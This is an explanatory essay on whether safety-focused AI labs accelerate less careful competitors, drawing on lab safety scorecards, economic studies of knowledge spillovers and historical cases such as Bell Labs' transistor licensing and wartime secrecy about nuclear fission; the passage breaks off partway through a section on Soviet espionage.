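# Do safety-focused AI labs speed up less careful rivals?

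## What would it mean for a careful lab to speed up a careless one?

Frontier labs are the few companies whose AI models are among the most capable in the world at the time. Some of their founders believed from the start that advanced AI could do enormous harm, but went ahead because they thought somebody would build it and wanted careful people to be among the builders. A safety-focused lab is one that says reducing the dangers of AI is a main reason it exists, regardless of how well it has lived up to that aim.

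Supporters of this reasoning admit that it has a weak point. Competitors can pick up a careful lab's discoveries by reading its papers, hiring its staff, downloading its software and studying its models. They also watch its progress and may hurry to match it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "real tension" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practice, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

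### The labs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. In a conversation that McDowell (2026) wrote up, Hassabis recalled pitching investors on a plan to solve intelligence first, then use it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in 2014 and later merged it with its own research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. ITPro's *Demis Hassabis* linked the merger to Google's rivalry with OpenAI and Microsoft.

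OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to work for the benefit of humanity as a whole, and warned that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". It also strongly encouraged researchers to publish their papers and code, and promised to share any patents with the world. So one of the first labs to worry in public about AI also set out to give its knowledge away. The statement on OpenAI's website now says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", while the copy that Conn (2015) posted in *OpenAI Announced* on the day of the launch reads "as is possible safely".

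Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is the clearest case of a safety-focused lab. Former OpenAI staff started it. When it announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, it described itself as "an AI safety and research company" (Anthropic, 2021). Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the founders started the company because they thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and they were not confident that it would go well.

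Meta, which owns Facebook, was already a large, established internet company when it entered AI. Elon Musk's xAI, which recent sources call SpaceXAI, makes the Grok models. Both companies are still competing. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reviewed three July 2026 releases, which were OpenAI's GPT-5.6, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Leading Chinese developers include Alibaba Cloud (which makes the Qwen models), DeepSeek and Z.ai. All three have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Mistral, the best-known European developer, has too.

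Judged by their stated aims, Anthropic is clearly a safety-focused lab and OpenAI was one when it was founded. DeepMind is harder to classify. Hassabis's two-step pitch didn't mention safety, but Legg talks at length about aligning superhuman models in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. The host also asks whether DeepMind has done more to speed up capabilities or safety. People don't divide very neatly by their labs' founding aims either. Musk, for example, co-chaired OpenAI before starting xAI.

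### Who is careful?

Few companies would call themselves careless, and outsiders disagree about which ones are. The most systematic attempt to compare them is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published about twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. For the latest edition, from July 2026, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, covering 37 indicators in six domains, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each in the domains they knew best. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A, and averaged them within each domain and then across the six domains.

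| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ | yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- | yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ | yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D | no |
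| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D | no |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- | no |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- | no |

("Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's, and its research towards that end.)

The Future of Life Institute sent every company a survey to fill gaps in the public record, and the last column shows that the five that answered are also the top five. Companies that care about safety may be more willing to fill in a safety survey, or filling it in may give the reviewers more to reward. Probably both are true. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators. The institute concedes that companies control what they disclose, so reviewers struggle to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't independently check the companies' claims. The reviewers also decided for themselves how much weight to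 give each indicator within a domain.

Other critics object to who is doing the grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reject that policy for reasons that have little to do with carelessness. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises open models. It sees a real danger in a few companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else", and regards models that anyone can inspect as the check on that danger. Whether someone considers an open release careful or reckless can depend on whether they worry more about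 the concentration of power or about misuse by terrorists and criminals.

Even the word "safe" means different things on different scorecards. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A company could score well on it without any plan for what to do if it lost control of its systems. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) says the institute's scores do not certify how any particular model behaves in use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the labs' written safety policies and gives credit for having a commitment, whatever its quality. A company can therefore earn marks for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything.

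Still, the comparisons are useful. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which reviews a number of earlier scorings, finds that nearly all of them found considerable differences between companies, despite the same problem of non-disclosure. In the institute's table, the gap between the top three and the rest is wide enough to take seriously, but the finer ordering is not reliable. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are a hundredth of a point apart, and between the winter and summer editions Meta climbed from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. "Careful" is also relative here, since the best grade any company received was a C+. A claim that one lab sped up a less careful rival therefore needs to specify the labs and the date, because Anthropic helping OpenAI is different from either of them helping xAI.

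### Spillover, demonstration and pressure

People who worry about careful labs often say that they "fuel the race". The phrase runs together three effects that work in different ways.

Suppose a lab spends a year finding a better way to train models and then publishes it. A rival's engineers read the paper and have the method running within a few weeks. This is a knowledge spillover, in which one organisation uses knowledge that another produced without paying the full cost of producing it. To detect a spillover, an investigator can look for the method in the rival's technical reports, for citations and reused code, or for a former employee of the first lab on the team that built the rival's version. Labs can limit spillovers by controlling what information gets out. They can delay, shorten or withhold results, which is called publication restraint, and they can tighten security.

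In a demonstration effect, rivals learn only that something is possible, but that is enough to tell them where to look. In 2022 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-3 model that could insert text into the middle of a document, which was surprising because models of that type write strictly from left to right. But a researcher who knew how they worked could make a good guess at the method from the feature alone: cut a passage out of the middle of each training document, paste it at the end, and train the model on the rearranged text. Withholding the paper does little good when rivals can infer this much from the product. To prevent a demonstration effect, a lab has to keep the result itself quiet, which means giving up the revenue from it and the chance to warn the public about what AI can now do. Demonstration effects are also harder to document, because researchers who act on a hint have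 no paper to cite. The best sign would be that researchers at a rival lab switch from one line of work to another soon after the announcement, without access to the details.

Competitive pressure can speed up a rival even if the rival learns nothing from the careful lab. The rival's managers fear losing customers, staff or investors' patience, so they spend more or move sooner than they otherwise would. If Google merged its two AI groups because OpenAI and Microsoft were gaining on it, as ITPro's account suggests, that was competitive pressure and required no leaked secrets. Evidence for such pressure would include budgets, changes to release dates, and what executives wrote to each other at the time. Keeping methods secret won't relieve this pressure while the careful lab is selling a strong product. An agreement among the labs, regulation that binds all of them, or a decision by the careful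 lab to stay behind the frontier could help.

Competitive pressure may also lead a rival to cut safety testing, a worry that spillovers alone do not raise. To bring a release forward by three months, a rival has to cut some of its planned work. If it cuts product polishing, little harm follows, but if it cuts safety testing, it becomes less careful as well as faster. A rival that gets a method for free does not face this pressure and could in principle spend the time it saved on testing. Competitive pressure also affects more careful labs. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and some of them cited what competitors might do.

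One event can have all three effects. A lab that launches a model with a detailed technical paper teaches its rivals a method, shows them that a result is possible and threatens their sales. If the threat to sales caused most of the speed-up, a lab that responds by publishing less will lose the benefits of openness and do little to slow its rivals.

### Counting the months

The speedup that matters is counterfactual acceleration, which is how much earlier a rival reaches a capability than it would have without the first lab's action. The date the rival would otherwise have reached it can't be observed.

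In an invented case, a lab finds a method in month 0, and a rival working alone would find it in month 18. The lab publishes a paper in month 3, and the rival needs four months to absorb it, so the rival has the method in month 7. The paper speeds the rival up by 18 − 7 = 11 months.

Now suppose an employee was going to leave the lab for the rival anyway, and would have brought the method over by month 12. Without the paper, the rival would have had the method in month 12, so the paper's own effect is 12 − 7 = 5 months. The paper is the same as before, but its effect is different because the rival had another way to get the method.

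The example shows why the effects of separate channels can't be added together. Taken alone, the paper speeds up the rival by 11 months and the employee's move by 18 − 12 = 6. The sum is 17, yet the rival gained only 11, because it can acquire the method only once. When each channel is enough by itself, the rival gets the method through the earliest one, and that channel's contribution is only its lead over the next earliest. Withholding the paper would therefore delay the rival by five months. To delay it by all eleven, the lab's managers would also have to prevent the employee's move.

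Channels can also depend on each other, and then adding up their separate effects understates the total. Papers leave out details that the employee may be able to supply. Suppose the rival would succeed in month 18 with neither the paper nor the employee, in month 14 with only the paper, in month 12 with only the employee, and in month 6 with both. The paper alone saves four months and the employee alone saves six, which adds up to ten, but together they save twelve.

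All of these figures depend on the assumption that the rival would have found the method alone in month 18, which no one can observe. Parallel discovery, where two groups find the same thing separately at about the same time, is a real possibility whenever several labs are working on the same problem. If the rival would have found the method alone in month 9, the paper saved it two months and the employee's move made no difference. The record would be the same in both cases, with a discovery in month 0, a paper in month 3 and the rival having the method in month 7. So a short lag between leader and follower is weak evidence of copying unless there is independent reason to think the follower would have been slow on its own.

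### What the rival can use

The four months of absorption in the example are an assumption. The actual time would depend on the rival's absorptive capacity, which is the skills, staff and equipment an organisation needs to use outside knowledge. A lab whose staff have trained large models can read a paper, guess the settings it omits and have a working version in weeks. A lab without such staff may fail to reproduce the result at all. Much of what a lab needs to train a large model is know-how about what goes wrong and how to fix it, which papers seldom contain.

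Access to chips can matter even more. Training a frontier model and doing the trial runs beforehand both take very large numbers of specialised chips. A rival needs both the method and the chips, so it reaches the capability only once it has both. Suppose the rival in the example will not have enough chips until month 20. It will reach the capability then whether it understands the method in month 7, with the paper, or in month 18, without it, so the paper saves it no time. If the chips arrive in month 14, the paper saves four months instead of eleven.

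Labs short of computing power can sometimes gain a lot from papers, because some papers show how to use less of it. Suppose a paper's method needs so little computing power that the chips the rival will own by month 9 are enough to run it. A lab with plenty of chips would use the method to save money, but the rival gains the capability in month 9 instead of month 18.

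## How did inventions leak from industrial laboratories to their competitors?

The delays in the example of the paper and the departing employee were made up. Economists have estimated real ones, mostly by asking companies how long their competitors took to find out about an invention and copy it.

### How long it took to hear and to copy

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield noted that nobody had systematically studied how fast technical information reaches rival firms. For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* he collected data from 100 American companies. On average, rivals knew about a company's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Details of how the product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

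A leaked decision to develop a product may do more damage than it seems to. If the product takes three years to develop, rivals will typically have heard of the project by the time it is half finished. They can then start their own research, or hire people with the right skills, before there is anything on the market to copy.

In *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021) analysed a 2014 survey that put questions like Mansfield's to companies in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The 423 firms all did research but were mostly small, with 46 employees on average. Some 65% said that important research decisions had leaked to competitors, and 46% said that somebody had copied their products or processes in the past ten years. Leaks took about 15 months on average, which is in the middle of Mansfield's range, although one might have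 expected digital communication to shorten the lag after the 1980s. Copies appeared about 19 months after launch.

The answers about whether a leak happened deserve more trust than the estimates of how long it took. In pilot interviews, firms found the first question easy and the second hard, and fewer than a quarter of the sample gave any estimate of the time. Mansfield's respondents may well have had the same trouble. These surveys also miss leaks that companies never noticed.

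A rival that has heard of an invention still has to make it work. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), by Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, compared the cost and time of innovation with those of legal imitation for 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation and took about 70% as long. Other firms had already copied 34 of the products, and the figures for the other 14 are the innovators' own estimates. Mansfield later reviewed the results in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*.

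Imitation times and costs varied widely around these averages. For about half of the products, the imitator took either less than 40% as long as the innovator or longer than the innovator. In about one case in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator's patents did not reveal the know-how it had gained from years of making related products.

The 70% figure compares the imitator's time with the innovator's, so it does not measure counterfactual acceleration, which depends on how long the imitator would have taken alone. A firm with weaker staff might have needed twice the innovator's time. The figure also counts only the time after the imitator begins its research. Suppose a product takes 48 months to develop, and a rival hears of the project in month 15 and starts at once. If the rival needs 70% of the innovator's time, or about 34 months, it will finish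 in month 49, a month after the original goes on sale. In practice, a rival that starts so early will probably be slower because it has no finished product to take apart.

Patents often delayed imitators only briefly. Imitators copied 60% of the patented, successful products in the sample within four years. Firms thought that patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%. Patents raised the cost of copying most in the drug industry, where a competitor could otherwise work out a medicine's composition cheaply and quickly. For two unpatented products, the innovators thought that a patent would have made copying easier, because the application would have disclosed what they had kept secret.

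Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time between the first commercial sale of 46 major product innovations and the arrival of later competitors. It averaged almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century and 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986. Leakage need not explain all of this fall. More companies may have had the money and engineers to enter a promising market later in the century, and some of them may have brought their own designs. Because the sample includes only major innovations, it also leans towards products that turned out to be worth competing over.

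Citations provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used them to measure how quickly scientific papers spread through the US economy. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for the same companies' technology. Academic science spread faster still. A citation appears only after the second team has done its own work and published it, so the knowledge must have arrived earlier. But the comparison still suggests that ideas travel faster when researchers compete to publish them first.

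### Bell Labs and the transistor

Companies have also handed over important inventions on purpose. In 1947, physicists at Bell Labs built the first working transistor, an electronic switch and amplifier that modern computer chips contain by the billion. Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which ran almost all of America's long-distance telephone network. The US government sued to break up AT&T in January 1949, and less than three years later Bell was teaching other companies how to make transistors.

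Bell's first course on the transistor, in September 1951, was for military users. According to the Computer History Museum's *1952*, over 100 people from 40 companies came to a nine-day symposium the following April, which included a tour of AT&T's transistor factory. A licence cost $25,000, which counted towards later royalties. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) explains that visitors learned much practical manufacturing knowledge that patents leave out. Bell also turned the material into books, which engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook".

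Bell had two reasons to share the transistor. PBS recounts that Mervin Kelly, then in charge of Bell Labs, wanted to show during the lawsuit that the company shared its inventions willingly. Kelly also expected other laboratories to improve the transistor and AT&T to profit from the improvements. Jack Morton, a Bell engineer, argued for sharing on the same grounds.

Nagler and colleagues measured the effect of the licences by comparing 72 of Bell's transistor patents with other companies' patents from the same year and technical field that had the same number of citations before 1952. If both groups would otherwise have kept attracting citations at similar rates, any gap that opened after the symposium measures the effect of opening the technology. The extra citations to the transistor patents amounted to about 135% of the comparison group's average. Companies that had attended the courses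 increased their follow-on patenting most relative to their earlier levels, but most of the extra citations came from inventors who had not attended. Citations did not rise further when royalties fell to zero in 1956, which suggests that access mattered more than price.

Ordinary patents may not be a fair comparison for the transistor, so Nagler and colleagues also compared citations to the *same* patents from fields close to telecommunications, where Bell kept control of the market, and from more distant fields. They found the expected increase only in the distant fields. They couldn't fully separate the effect of the licences from that of the training, or tell whether the inventions that followed were additional or would have come later anyway. They give the example of Jack Kilby, who attended Bell's course for his employer and later co-invented the integrated circuit, which puts many components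 on one chip. They think someone would probably have invented the integrated circuit eventually, but doubt that Kilby would have done so by 1959 without Bell.

The lawsuit ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement under which AT&T avoided a breakup. In return, Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications. The decree made 7,820 patents available, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force, and more than half of them had their main use outside telecommunications.

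Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied the effect by matching Bell's patents with similar patents from other companies, the method that Nagler and colleagues later borrowed. Their working-paper version (2017) covers 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit and about 70,000 comparison patents. Both groups were cited at the same rate until 1954, when Bell offered compulsory licensing to settle the lawsuit. Bell's patents began to be cited more in 1955, and over five years other companies cited them 17% more than they otherwise would have, or about 1,000 extra citations.

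Young and small companies did most of the extra follow-on patenting. Start-ups and individual inventors increased theirs by 32%, and large, old companies by only about 6%. Companies that gained nothing from the decree did not start citing Bell's patents more, which makes it less likely that Bell's fields had just become fashionable. Citations are still an imperfect measure, because patent examiners add some of them and because they indicate that someone built on an idea but not how much time it saved.

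In telecommunications equipment, the market the government had sued over, innovation did not increase. AT&T's telephone companies bought their equipment from AT&T's own factories and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so newcomers could use Bell's patents for free but had almost nobody to sell to. A lack of chips can hold back rivals in AI in much the same way.

### Researchers who left, and researchers who talked

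Watzinger and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chipmaker Intel, as seeing "a direct connection" between Bell's liberal licensing and the departure of its researchers. Gordon Teal left Bell for Texas Instruments, which wanted to mass-produce transistors. William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, left to start Shockley Semiconductor in California. A licence gave a company the right to make transistors, and a former Bell researcher knew how to make them well, so each was worth more with the other. The same is true of a paper and an employee who can fill in its gaps.

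Eight of Shockley's employees resigned in 1957 and founded Fairchild Semiconductor, where Robert Noyce became the other co-inventor of the integrated circuit. In 1968 Noyce and Moore left Fairchild to found Intel. The founders took knowledge with them each time, but the eight who left Shockley also wanted to make silicon transistors, which he was neglecting in favor of a different device. Crediting his lab with everything Fairchild did would therefore overstate the leak.

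The knowledge an inventor brings does not all stay with the new employer. Oettl and Agrawal (2008) studied inventors who moved between countries and found that other organisations in the new country gained knowledge as well as the hiring firm. The firm that lost the inventor also gained, by drawing more on knowledge from the inventor's new firm and country. A lab that loses a researcher to a rival may therefore learn more about the rival's work.

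An employer can try to prevent such moves with a non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to join or start a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce most such promises since the nineteenth century. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that this helped Silicon Valley overtake the cluster of technology firms along Route 128 near Boston, because Massachusetts did enforce them. California adopted its rule long before the computer industry existed, so the industry can't have influenced that decision. But the two regions also differed in their products, customers and business culture, and two regions are too few to separate the law's effect from the effects of those differences.

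Michigan came closer to an experiment in 1985, when its legislature passed an antitrust law that repealed the state's ban on non-competes, apparently by accident. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to track inventors' moves between employers. They compared the change in Michigan with the change in states that still did not enforce non-competes. Michigan's inventors became less likely to switch employers, and the effect was stronger for those with narrow specialities or with skills tied to their firm. Because employers hadn't lobbied for the change, this is good evidence that enforcing non-competes causes people to stay with their employers.

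That result is only the first step in showing that non-competes slow down rivals. One would also have to show that the people who stayed would have brought something the rivals lacked and couldn't get another way. Patent records also miss anyone who moved without patenting again.

Inventions also leaked through conversation. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, asked whether engineers would reveal their firm's know-how to colleagues at competing firms, and found that in at least one industry the answer was "quite uniformly yes". Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, surveyed 294 technical managers in the American specialty steel and mini-mill industry and found that 83% had given technical information to someone at another steel firm in the past year. Among those whom an outside colleague had asked for help, only 2% had never given any.

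Mansfield called this leakage, but Schrader thought it was trade. In one of his examples, a mill superintendent who couldn't get a new casting machine to work phoned a friend at a direct competitor that had the same machine. The friend helped, and the superintendent then owed him a favour. Schrader found that managers usually decided whether to share information in line with their firm's interests, and there was some evidence in his data that firms whose staff took part did better financially. He also pointed to a survey by Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in which most of the 650 research managers believed that competitors could duplicate a typical unpatented invention in a reasonable time, for much less than it had cost the innovator. If a rival is about to work something out anyway, a firm gains a favour and loses little by sharing it.

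Leaks can also benefit the firm that leaks, because engineers who say nothing to competitors hear less from them. A firm that stops these exchanges therefore slows itself down as well as its rivals. But steelmakers mostly traded small improvements, and Schrader expected them to guard anything that would let a competitor beat them on quality.

### Xerox PARC and Hadoop

In the 1970s researchers at Xerox PARC, the copier company's laboratory in Palo Alto, built a personal computer with a mouse, windows and a screen that could display any image. Steve Jobs and a group of Apple engineers saw a demonstration in late 1979, after Apple let Xerox buy some Apple shares. Apple released the Lisa in 1983 and the Macintosh in 1984, both with windows and a mouse. In popular accounts, Apple got all its ideas for the modern computer from that visit.

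Apple had started both the Lisa and the Macintosh before the visit. Jef Raskin, who began the Macintosh project, already knew PARC's work and had been arguing for a graphical screen. Bill Atkinson was already writing graphics software for the Lisa. Douglas Engelbart had shown a mouse in public in 1968, before PARC existed. So the visit can't explain why Apple was working on graphical computers. It probably convinced Jobs that the approach deserved a lot more money, and it gave the engineers a target.

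Atkinson later recalled that he thought he had seen the Xerox machine redraw overlapping windows automatically as the user moved them. It couldn't do that, but because he believed somebody had solved the problem, he kept working until he solved it himself. This was an almost pure demonstration effect, since Xerox had no method to leak. Apple soon began learning from Xerox in other ways too. Larry Tesler, who had helped give the demonstration, joined Apple in 1980, and after that nobody could cleanly separate what Apple had learned from the demonstration and what it had learned through hiring.

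Google's inventions leaked through publication, without a visit and, at first, without any hiring. In 2003 and 2004 Google's engineers published two papers on how the company stored and processed copies of the web on thousands of cheap computers. The first described a file system that cuts large files into chunks and keeps each chunk on several machines, so that no data is lost when one of them breaks. The second described MapReduce, a way of dividing a calculation among many machines. To count how often each word appears on a billion web pages, for example, the system has each machine list the words in its share of the pages, with a count for each. It then sends all the entries for the same word to one machine, which adds them up. A programmer writes only the counting and adding steps, and the software distributes the work and recovers from failures.

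Google released the papers but not the code. Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella were building a free search engine called Nutch, and were struggling to run it on more than a few machines. To solve this problem, they used the papers to write their own versions of both systems. Yahoo, which competed with Google in search, hired Cutting in 2006 and assigned a team of engineers to the software, by then called Hadoop. By 2008 Yahoo was using it to build its search index.

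Google's papers clearly helped Cutting and Cafarella, who said openly what they were copying. Their years of work on the same problem had given them the absorptive capacity to understand and apply the papers quickly. Yahoo still needed a team of engineers and about two years to make Hadoop reliable at full scale. A description of a working system seems to have saved outsiders much of the search for a design, but much less of the engineering.

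### Separating what rivals gain from what they lose

Google's research gave Yahoo a useful design but also made Google a more dangerous competitor. Yahoo's later performance would reflect both effects. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated these two kinds of effect in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), using data on many American firms.

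Their idea was to measure closeness twice. Two firms are close in technology if their patents fall into the same technical classes in similar proportions, and close in the market if they earn their sales in the same industries. IBM and Intel, for example, worked on similar technology, but for the most part one sold computers and the other sold chips. For each firm *i*, the economists then added up other firms' research in two ways:

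- technology pool of firm *i* = Σ (technological closeness of *i* and *j*) × (research stock of *j*)
- rivalry pool of firm *i* = Σ (market closeness of *i* and *j*) × (research stock of *j*)

Each sum runs over all other firms *j*. A firm's research stock is its accumulated research spending, with older spending counting for less. If knowledge spills over, a larger technology pool should raise a firm's productivity, patenting and stock-market value. If rivals take business from a firm, a larger rivalry pool should lower the firm's stock-market value but not its productivity.

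Firms in the same field may all spend more on research because the field has become promising. To account for this, Bloom and his co-authors used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others for reasons unrelated to new discoveries. They found that firms gained knowledge from other firms' research but also lost business because of it, and that on average the gains outweighed the losses. *R&D Spillovers, Appropriability and R&D Intensity* uses survey data to draw a related distinction between the flow of information among rivals and a firm's ability to profit from its own inventions.

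The method would be hard to apply to AI labs. It works because many firms share a technology without sharing customers, or the other way round. Frontier labs train similar models and sell them to many of the same customers, so the two pools would be almost identical and researchers couldn't separate their effects. Lost business also differs from competitive pressure, because a company that loses sales to a rival may either speed up or leave the market.

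### Imitators that nobody feared

AI labs resemble these laboratories in some ways. They depend on practical know-how, as the transistor makers did, and many of their researchers work in California, where employers can't enforce non-competes.

Some of the companies behind these inventions had little to lose from imitation. Bell could hardly lose from transistor radios once the decree had barred it from selling anything outside telecommunications. Xerox owned shares in Apple, and Google made its money from advertising, not from selling file systems. The economists Bessen and Nuvolari found that earlier inventors who shared knowledge freely with competitors could still profit, because an older technology stayed in use alongside the new one for a decade or more. Companies that did worry about imitation worried about money. If Sony made a poor radio with a licensed transistor, the harm fell on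 Sony's customers rather than on Bell.

The economists who studied these cases mostly, and reasonably, treat the spread of knowledge as a benefit. Watzinger and colleagues count the 32% rise among start-ups and individual inventors as a success of the decree. A lab that fears careless newcomers might see the same rise as a worry. To judge the risk, it would also need to know who the newcomers were and what precautions they took, which can't be learned from patent citations.

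Governments sometimes restricted who could read about new inventions. Nagler and colleagues had to leave 27 of Bell's patents out of their study because secrecy orders during the Second World War had delayed the patents' publication.

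## Has withholding research slowed others down in the past?

The secrecy orders that delayed some of Bell's patents were legally binding. More than a year before Congress authorised such orders, a few physicists tried to keep a discovery from Nazi Germany by persuading one another not to publish it.

### Nuclear fission

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei and the reaction would keep itself going. Such a chain reaction might run a power station if controlled, or be a bomb if not, so physicists wanted to know how many neutrons each split released.

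Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart describes how Szilard asked others to keep quiet. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French work. Szilard later recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he had argued against publication, but according to Weart the letter mostly explained a cable that might follow. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

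Columbia's physicists had just found the same thing, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a more careful plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, which would prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would get copies privately. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers.

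Joliot-Curie refused. He had seen a press report that made it look as if Americans were already announcing the key facts, though the result it described was harmless. He also disliked secrecy on principle, needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and doubted that everyone would keep a pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. In April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission.

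The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper still convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, which began to support research. Weart thinks the paper may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union. Readers didn't need the exact number to learn that the idea might work, so this was largely a demonstration effect.

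Physicists kept publishing freely for about another year, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of the bomb. Then Szilard had more success in getting a result withheld. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption and found that it absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but a senior colleague took Szilard's side and Fermi kept it secret.

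Later that year German scientists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They gave up on carbon and pursued heavy water, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Fermi's unpublished carbon measurement is the best evidence that withholding a single result can hold back a rival for years. But secrecy worked because the Germans had measured carbon incorrectly, and the published figure would have corrected their mistake. Otherwise, it would have gained a few months at most. Germany's programme was also small. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, cited an estimate of about 1,000 people and recalled that Werner Heisenberg, the programme's best-known physicist, asked for very little money in 1942.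 Germany might well have failed to build a bomb even with a working graphite reactor. Secrecy also misled friendly scientists in Britain, who continued to think carbon was an unlikely choice.

The voluntary system didn't keep all sensitive research out of print. In May 1940 Louis Turner at Princeton wrote a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. He had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But in June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the same process. They saw no connection with bombs, so they had no reason to withhold it.

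Protests over that letter helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, get journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled what American physicists published about fission. It approved harmless papers for publication and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. A Berkeley team discovered Turner's new element, plutonium, that December and submitted its results to the *Physical Review*, which held them until April 1946 (APS News, 2024).

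The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through recent American, British and German journals, found nothing about fission, and correctly concluded that scientists in those countries were working on it in secret. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought the letter may have played some role but said nobody yet knew what had revived the project (Pais 1990, *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*). The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books, also doubted that the letter would have been enough by itself. Soviet spies had by then delivered much better evidence.

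### How much time did the spies save?

In July 1941 a committee of British physicists reported that an atomic bomb was feasible. A spy got the report to Moscow by October, and for almost a year nobody there acted on it. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the report was a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942. Igor Kurchatov, who became its scientific head, read the report that autumn and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

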